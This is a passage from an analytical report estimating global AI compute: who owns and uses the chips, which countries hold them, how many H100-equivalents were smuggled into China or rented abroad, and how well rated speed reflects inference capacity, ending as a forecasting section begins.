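Epoch AI reports that Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the Abilene site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Depending on what "owner" means, the same chips could appear under Crusoe, Blue Owl or Oracle.

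### Why holdings and contracts don't add up

The five hyperscalers held about 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That total already includes most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Adding OpenAI's 1.74 million and Anthropic's 1.19 million would give an inflated total of 17.1 million, or 86% of the world's compute. Owners and users therefore need separate totals to avoid double counting.

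The owner dataset counts chips sold and the user dataset counts chips running, so subtracting one from the other can overstate how much compute is in use for other purposes. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, but only about 3.42 million were running. DeepMind used 1.58 million, which left about 1.8 million running for other purposes. Subtracting DeepMind's chips from all those Google owned would give 3.4 million.

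Contract values, like backlogs, can imply far more capacity than is in use. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 imply that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year. Estimating Meta's chips from the contract's annual average would have overstated its use about threefold.

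The ownership figures will also have to change because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Broadcom spoke of supplying one gigawatt in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. That would be 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. An analyst who kept crediting every TPU to Google and also added Anthropic's purchases would count those chips twice.

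Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this compute, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%. OpenAI does not pay for the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI leaves it out. That compute could be equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or over 400,000 H100e, and including it would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

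### What better user estimates would still miss

Even exact totals would not show how each developer divides its chips between research, training and inference. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference. For Anthropic, Epoch AI can say only that most of its compute spending that year went to research and training. Epoch AI has no such breakdown for DeepMind, whose research runs on Google's chips, as do Google products used by billions of people.

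Epoch AI counts a chip as "used" if the developer has it available, and does not estimate how often it is idle. A developer that leaves some chips idle outside its busiest hours therefore has the same total as one that runs the same number of chips constantly.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Google's cloud customers and Google's and Meta's other products account for perhaps 2.7 million more. There is no public estimate of who used the remaining 7 million or so.

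Governments are part of this remainder, but their share is unknown. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its name for projects that governments outside the United States support. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects, so the category does not measure government use. National laboratories own some chips. Small businesses mostly rent, and their use cannot be separated from their cloud provider's total. The same is true of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tesla is unusual among companies that buy their own chips in having published a figure, 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

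### Does concentration make oversight easier?

Concentrated ownership makes chips easier to count. If a government obtained complete inventories from five companies, it could account for about 71% of the world's AI compute without estimating prices or counting cooling fans.

Those inventories would show much less about who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, and Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site serves Anthropic and the Emirati company G42. When a cloud company runs a model for its customers, thousands of them may share the same servers within an hour, and an inventory would not show which of them was responsible for the work.

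Large training runs are easier to notice because they occupy so many chips for so long. Completing Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours in 90 days would take about 114,000 H100s, and a cloud company could hardly overlook a tenant of that size. But the company would see only the compute that the tenant rented from it. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so a government would have to combine records from all four to know Anthropic's total. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would help, but if they covered only direct customers, they would miss anyone renting from those customers.

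Companies outside the top five held about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough in principle for 50 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. Many of those chips are in clusters too small for such a run, but CoreWeave alone had enough chips for seven. Epoch AI counts at least dozens of neoclouds and has no comprehensive breakdown of what they own.

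## In which countries are the chips, and how many were smuggled?

Chips are often in a different country from the companies that own or use them. Customs records are the best evidence of where the chips went, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and must cross a border to reach a data centre anywhere else. Customs offices record the type of goods, their value and the countries involved in order to collect duties and measure trade, so converting their records into a number of chips requires several assumptions.

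### What customs records contain

The product codes that countries share for classifying goods cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a website that charts trade data. In 2023, when deliveries of AI chips grew roughly sixfold, world imports under the code for processors and controllers fell from $356 billion to $304 billion, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Many AI chips are also shipped inside servers, which share their codes with other computers.

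Reports citing the same agency can give different totals. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration, so they may have grouped the product codes differently.

Trade statistics mostly measure value, and the value of an AI server varies a lot. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 AI servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, or about 735,000 ringgit each, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they seized another 30, worth about 1.7 million ringgit each, based on figures in Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*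 (2026). The senders had declared the servers as "computer components" and "electric components". If nobody had checked, any count based on the customs code for servers would have missed them.

Re-exports cause further errors. OEC lists Hong Kong, a re-export hub, as the leading importer of processors in 2023, and adding up every country's imports would double-count the chips that pass through it. When goods are re-exported secretly, trade records show them in the wrong country. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had legally delivered to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte identified the rack by its serial numbers, which trade statistics do not include.

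### National shares

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a dataset that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the yearly figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

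China's share is larger if one counts chips instead of computing capacity. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts its share of chips at about 18%, which means the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's slow H20 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China legally bought about 1.5 million of them. That would be over 7% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only about 1% of the total capacity.

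The share of compute in China also differs from the share that Chinese companies own, partly because these companies build data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. If it had approved them, Chinese companies would have owned over a million more H100e outside China.

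Smuggling into China makes sales data understate the compute there. If a Malaysian company buys a server and secretly sends it to Shanghai, sales data still list the Malaysian company as the buyer. An estimate based on customs records may also miss the server, depending on what the importer told Chinese customs.

### The gap in the Malaysian figures

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

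Smugglers have more reason to lie when a server leaves Malaysia than when it arrives in China. Selling chips that are under US export controls is legal in China. Malaysia has required a permit to export them since 2025, and even before that an accurate declaration could have attracted the attention of US investigators. If a server is declared as "components" when it leaves Malaysia and as a server when it arrives in China, it adds only to the Chinese figure.

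Legal trade could produce the same gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the next known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong who resells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Goods in transit through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's figures, and the two customs offices may classify the same machine under different codes. The servers could be ordinary or contain H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025. Freight and insurance, which import values normally include, are much too small to explain a sixfold difference.

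If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, they would contain about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 each, or 180,000 at the lower cost per H100e in a large US smuggling case. TrendForce's figures for Malaysia's GPU imports add up to $11.3 billion from January 2024 to April 2025. The gap is less than 30% of that sum, even though it covers eight more months, so most of the hardware that reached Malaysia could have stayed there.

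### Estimating from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. The paper combines two estimates of the same quantity, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and the other on the market for banned chips inside China.

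The estimate of diverted chips starts from indictments and press investigations:

smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, but Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion did, so it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

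The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 GPUs equals about 111,000 H100e. The missing chips may not be in China, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went there. It also reduces the total, typically by 20%, to allow for inaccurate reporting.

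The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It bases the median partly on research suggesting that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a 25% detection rate, that estimate implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China. The table divides that amount by other detection rates.

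| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 170,000 H100e |

Varying this assumption alone produces almost the whole interval. Further court cases could show what happened to the chips from Supermicro and Megaspeed, but not how many smugglers have not been caught.

### Estimating from the market in China

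The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, but its reporters spoke to only 25. A month later the New York Times reported nearly 100 online stores, but its reporters spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published less about the vendors.

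Sales per vendor are even less certain. Many sellers had only dozens of chips a month, but one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper end to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the United States blocked H20 sales and the Financial Times found one seller with almost $400 million of business. About 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, would make roughly 120,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI also assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which brings the total to nearly 150,000. The total could be much higher if a few vendors were very large.

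The resale estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. This makes the combined interval narrower than either original interval, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But both estimates rely on investigative journalism and include some of the same cases, so the combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, although its own interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

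### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and their sales largely from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling was already large enough to undermine US export controls significantly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, based its estimate for 2025 on CNAS's estimate for 2024. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

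| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. A little over half of the difference comes from a higher chip count, and the rest from assuming that more of the chips were Blackwells. The three estimates build on one another, so their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right.

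A single case can also change an estimate considerably. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

### Evidence since April 2026

The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutes. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some records lacked a weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round values.

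Together, these purchases and shipments are worth less than 1% of the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its report is good evidence of smugglers' routes but can't be used to estimate a national total.

A much larger allegation came in November, when The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this, and that the network allegedly also gave Chinese customers remote access to data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk gives the same $7.5 billion as the value of Megaspeed's reported purchases, some of which may never have left Southeast Asia.

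Even if the allegation is true, Epoch AI's total could already include some of the 240,000 chips, so adding them all might count some twice. At a detection rate of 25%, the estimate assumes three undetected chips for every detected one. Adding the 240,000 to the detected chips and still dividing by 25% would assume three more undetected chips for each of them.

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was taking place, and in 2025 Tom's Hardware quoted it as saying that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". The Shanghai rack is hard to reconcile with that statement, though it amounts to only about 180 H100e. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. After the United States tightened its licensing rules in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries.

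### China's total

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that it rents abroad.

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
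| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute at the time. That is close to China's 10% share in Epoch AI's import dataset, but the two estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took most of its figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI.

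A more independent check starts from demand. In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China needs for each use, such as training models, serving business customers and running recommendation systems. His estimate for the largest category of inference assumes that Chinese companies use AI models through paid interfaces about 40% as much as American ones, but developers in both countries publish little about this. If the true figure is 20%, the estimate for that category halves. He also warns that he may have missed some uses.

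The two ChinaTalk writers each arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and they compared results only after finishing. With assumptions this uncertain, the close match is partly luck. The match also can't confirm the smuggling estimate, because demand would be the same if China had smuggled fewer chips and rented more.

A reader's comment under the supply-side article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to dense 16-bit speed, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit speed.

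### Huawei's site in Horinger

Few Chinese data centres have public capacity estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. The estimate relies on satellite images, Epoch AI's cooling model and company disclosures. If ChinaTalk is right about the number of Ascend chips, the site holds about 12% of the total computing capacity of those chips. Public data show little about where the others are.

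Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute for leading AI models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as asking why China can't simply use four or ten times as many chips. That would take more electricity, judging by China's Horinger site, which has about 48,000 H100e per 100 megawatts of IT power, compared with 124,000 at OpenAI's Abilene site. Matching Abilene's capacity with Horinger's mix of chips would require about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power instead of 0.8.

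Epoch AI also lists a capital cost of $6.4 billion for Horinger. That is almost exactly 170 megawatts multiplied by Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is probably not evidence of what Huawei paid.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can use banned chips without importing them by renting servers abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). The chips stay in Malaysia, so neither customs records nor smuggling estimates count them as Chinese compute. Malaysia investigated and found no evidence of illicit chip trading. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

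ChinaTalk reached its estimate of about a million rented H100e by adding up Chinese companies' reported clusters abroad and scaling up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. In November 2026, using a new model, ChinaTalk put rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in April. Rented chips make up about a third, or 1.2 million H100e, of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. If 1.2 million is at most a fifth of the total, China would have access to at least 6 million H100e, more than twice the April estimate. ChinaTalk calls its new figures illustrative, and some of the increase may come from the change of model.

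The most specific evidence comes from data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites there with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. The tenants' identities are partly inferred. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Contracts can also be cancelled, as in early November, when Oracle withdrew from a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

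*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts from the compute left after subtracting what US AI developers rent, and the true number is probably near the lower end, according to the post. The cloud companies could narrow the range, but the four largest American providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

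## How much useful work does a unit of computing capacity represent?

All the totals in H100e describe rated speed. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* takes chips' speeds from their data sheets, which list how fast a chip would run if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data, as they often do in practice. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e because they contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. But the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference, as the think tank IFP points out.

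### Why memory limits the writing of text

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

Suppose that one H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters for a single user, and that each parameter takes up one byte (8 bits). Each token needs about two operations per parameter. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read data, as 3.35 terabytes per second. For each token, then:

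time for arithmetic = 140 billion operations ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 0.07 milliseconds

time for reading = 70 gigabytes ÷ 3,350 gigabytes per second = 21 milliseconds

Reading takes almost 300 times as long as calculating, so the chip can write at most 48 tokens a second and uses about 0.3% of its peak calculating speed. An H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes a second, could write up to 69 tokens a second, or 43% more.

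With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, arithmetic is the limit. The chip can read the parameters once, in 21 milliseconds, and use them for every token, but the arithmetic takes 566 milliseconds. Training also processes many tokens together, so peak speed is a much better guide to training speed than to decode speed.

Operators make decode more efficient by serving many users in one batch, because a single reading of the parameters then produces a token for each user. In the example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading at about 300 users. But each user also needs memory for a cache, a stored record of the text so far that the model uses to avoid processing it again. Once the parameters are loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for caches and the H200 has 71. Large batches also make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between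 the cost of a token and the speed at which one user receives tokens.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips (Blackwell chips in racks of 72) that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The chips are equivalent to about 8.6 million H100e, and the last column of the table is based on this figure.

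| Request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Output per H100e, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 2,300 |
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 700 |
| 128,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 0.5 billion | 58 |

The same hardware produces 40 times as much text from short requests as from long ones. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The last row is probably too low for coding agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent works through a task in many steps and returns to the same text repeatedly, so the chips can reuse the cache for that text.

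### Links, number formats and software

The largest models need several chips, which have to exchange data. At four bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. A standard server with eight B200s has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, so the parameters would leave almost no room for caches. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the model does not fit on one such server.

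Nvidia's NVL72 racks avoid this problem by joining 72 chips with fast links. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured the benefit of these links using SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX benchmark, which runs open models on real hardware. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server, although the two have similar rated speeds. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight chips.

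Halving the number of bits used to store each number also roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to read. Nvidia rates the B200 at 9,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, but the B200 counts as only 2.53 H100e because that unit uses 8-bit speeds for both. One H100e of newer chips can therefore do more work than an H100 if the model runs well in 4-bit. Epoch AI expects little further gain from smaller formats, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

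Better software can raise the output of chips already installed. Between December 2025 and January 2026, AMD's programmers raised the output of its chips on the model DeepSeek R1 by up to 100%, according to Patel and colleagues. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia doubled its throughput in the industry benchmark MLPerf through software alone. One widely used technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Such gains run out as output nears the hardware's limit, which is why the H200's results on one common software package did not change in four months.

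### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in autumn 2026 to measure what H100e leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the index estimates how much long-context inference a chip can do compared with a GB300. It combines prefill and decode for four model designs, at speeds of 50 to 400 tokens per second per request. It weights speeds logarithmically, so the range from 50 to 100 counts as much as that from 200 to 400. The result depends on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

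These inputs should distinguish between chips that count as equal in H100e. The GB300 figures in the table are those for a full rack divided by 72.

| Chip | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2.53 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| GB300 | about 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 3.2 TB/s |

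The H200 should score higher than the H100 on agentic inference, and the GB300 higher than the B200. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, across the world's chips, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the whole stock and no chips were retired, the chips added that year provided 3.6 times the initial inference capacity and 1.6 times the initial compute. Per H100e, the new chips therefore had 2.25 times the inference capacity of those already installed.

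Likely causes of that improvement are the links in the NVL72 racks, the GB300's larger memory and perhaps smaller number formats. Memory bandwidth can't explain it, because Blackwell chips have slightly less bandwidth per H100e than the H100.

The finding also differs from Epoch AI's own estimate six months earlier, in May 2026, which put the growth of both compute and inference capacity at 3.4-fold a year and found that long requests made hardly any difference. The May model required only 35 tokens per second for each user. Faster service means smaller batches, which makes memory and links more important, so the index's higher speeds may explain part of the change. They would not explain why the growth of compute fell from 3.4-fold to 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is best read as an estimate for fast work on long texts. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that even agents differ a great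 deal in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of memory, and predicts that operators will therefore use more specialised chips.

### Modelled and measured speed

Like the index, InferenceX's measurements show that newer chips are better at inference than their H100e suggests. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales table, a dollar spent on B300s buys about 1.5 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on H100s. Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times as much performance per dollar for the B300 as for the H100 on Qwen3.5, with the B300 running in 4-bit and the full cost of ownership included. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 rack outperformed H100s by up to 65 times on DeepSeek R1, with both in 8-bit. That maximum was measured at the speed that most favours the GB300, so it should not be read as an average.

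The AgentX tests come closest to the work that the index represents. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on different chips. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. A B300 server handling 384 sessions at once had 91% of the cached text it needed in its fast memory. A B200 server handling 196 sessions had only 73% there and fetched nearly 20% from slower memory. The two servers still performed about the same per dollar until the load was high.

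The ranking of chips can also change with the speed each user gets. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests of 8,000 tokens produced 255 tokens per second when each user got 75 tokens per second, and a B300 produced 247. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the B200 produced 117 and the B300 produced 193. The B200's 255 tokens per second are only about 100 per H100e, compared with 2,300 in Epoch AI's model for requests of the same length. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model, the users got faster service and the chips were not in a 72-chip rack, but the difference is still very large for one unit of capacity.

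A purely theoretical index would also favour chips with poor software. Epoch AI labels the speeds in its index "SOL", short for "speed of light", an engineering term for the fastest the hardware could possibly go. Before calibration, Epoch AI's May model overestimated InferenceX results fivefold on average. Such errors affect comparisons if they differ between chips, and Patel and colleagues found that AMD's chips lose more performance than Nvidia's when operators combine several optimisations. Even measured results depend on how much work each company has put into tuning. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on one measure of performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when an update to one software package put the B200 ahead.

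There are few comparable results for Google's and Amazon's chips. The August edition of AgentX covered neither company's chips, and Google did not enter its latest TPU in the MLPerf round that The Decoder describes. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, has a separate benchmark of how many agents a system can support per megawatt. That may be the more relevant measure for an owner short of electricity.

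### Do Chinese chips reach their rated speeds?

There is hardly any public evidence on how fast AI models run on Chinese chips. The chips in AgentX all come from Nvidia and AMD, and Chinese developers seldom say how fast their models run on Huawei's or Cambricon's hardware. Hugging Face staff conclude that American chips still outperform Chinese ones, and that running a model on hardware it wasn't designed for affects its performance. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that any change of chip can cause the same problem.

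AMD's results suggest how large the loss could be. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory as the B200, yet on DeepSeek V4 Pro it generated only 36% as many tokens at 75 tokens per second for each user. Patel and colleagues attribute AMD's weak 4-bit results mainly to software. Huawei needs to build the same kind of software, and US export controls also limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei's chips could fall furthest short in decode. But Chinese developers increasingly adapt their models to Chinese chips, which should narrow the gap.

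The shortfall's effect on national totals is easier to calculate than the shortfall itself. ChinaTalk's spring estimate of about 1.8 million H100e inside China included 904,000 from Chinese-made chips. If those chips achieved half the share of their peak speed that Nvidia's chips do, the total would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100e.

### Getting more from the same hardware

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, for example through better model designs, training data and training methods. Recent estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 3 to 60 times a year, mostly because researchers measure different things. Some compare the compute needed to train models of equal ability, while others compare the cost of running them or the price customers pay.

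Matching an existing model is usually easier than building the first of its kind, partly because the second developer can train a small model on the first one's answers. Estimates based on these later models will therefore show faster progress than estimates based on the leading models.

Prices vary even more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of any fall comes from better hardware. The rated computing power that a dollar buys has risen 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall in price in one year would leave a factor of about 7.6 for other causes, including better algorithms and smaller profit margins.

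In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues try to isolate the part of the fall in prices that comes from technical progress. They group models by benchmark score and track the lowest price in each group. When they included only models with open licences, prices fell much less and more evenly. Several companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should be closer to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that competition from cheap open models may also have pushed down the prices of closed ones, which would look like technical progress in the data.

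The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Repeating the analysis with other tests gave broadly similar but much noisier results, and one of the high-scoring groups contained only two data points. Combining many benchmarks should help, but Epoch AI describes its method of doing so as "just an early attempt".

The wide range of estimates for algorithmic progress makes it hard to infer capability from a count of chips. If hardware capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, developers can do 7.8 times as much at a fixed level of performance. If efficiency grows sixtyfold, they can do 156 times as much. A developer with a third of a competitor's chips would need methods a year ahead to get the same result at the lower rate, but only about three months ahead at the higher rate. GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, so even within one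 company, the larger training run need not produce the better model.

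## How far can the data support forecasts?

Most forecasts of AI compute extend a past growth rate, so a small change in the rate has a large effect a few years later. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October Epoch AI put the growth at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time follows from the yearly rate:

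doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 16-fold |
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 36-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 216-fold |

Designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Three years later, quarterly sales would be about 70 million H100e at the October rate and 160 million at the January rate. The difference is more than four times all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

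### Why the rate changed

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, because steady percentage growth then appears as a constant slope. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting quarter. The table applies this method to the complete quarters in Epoch AI's January dataset, from spring 2022 to September 2025.

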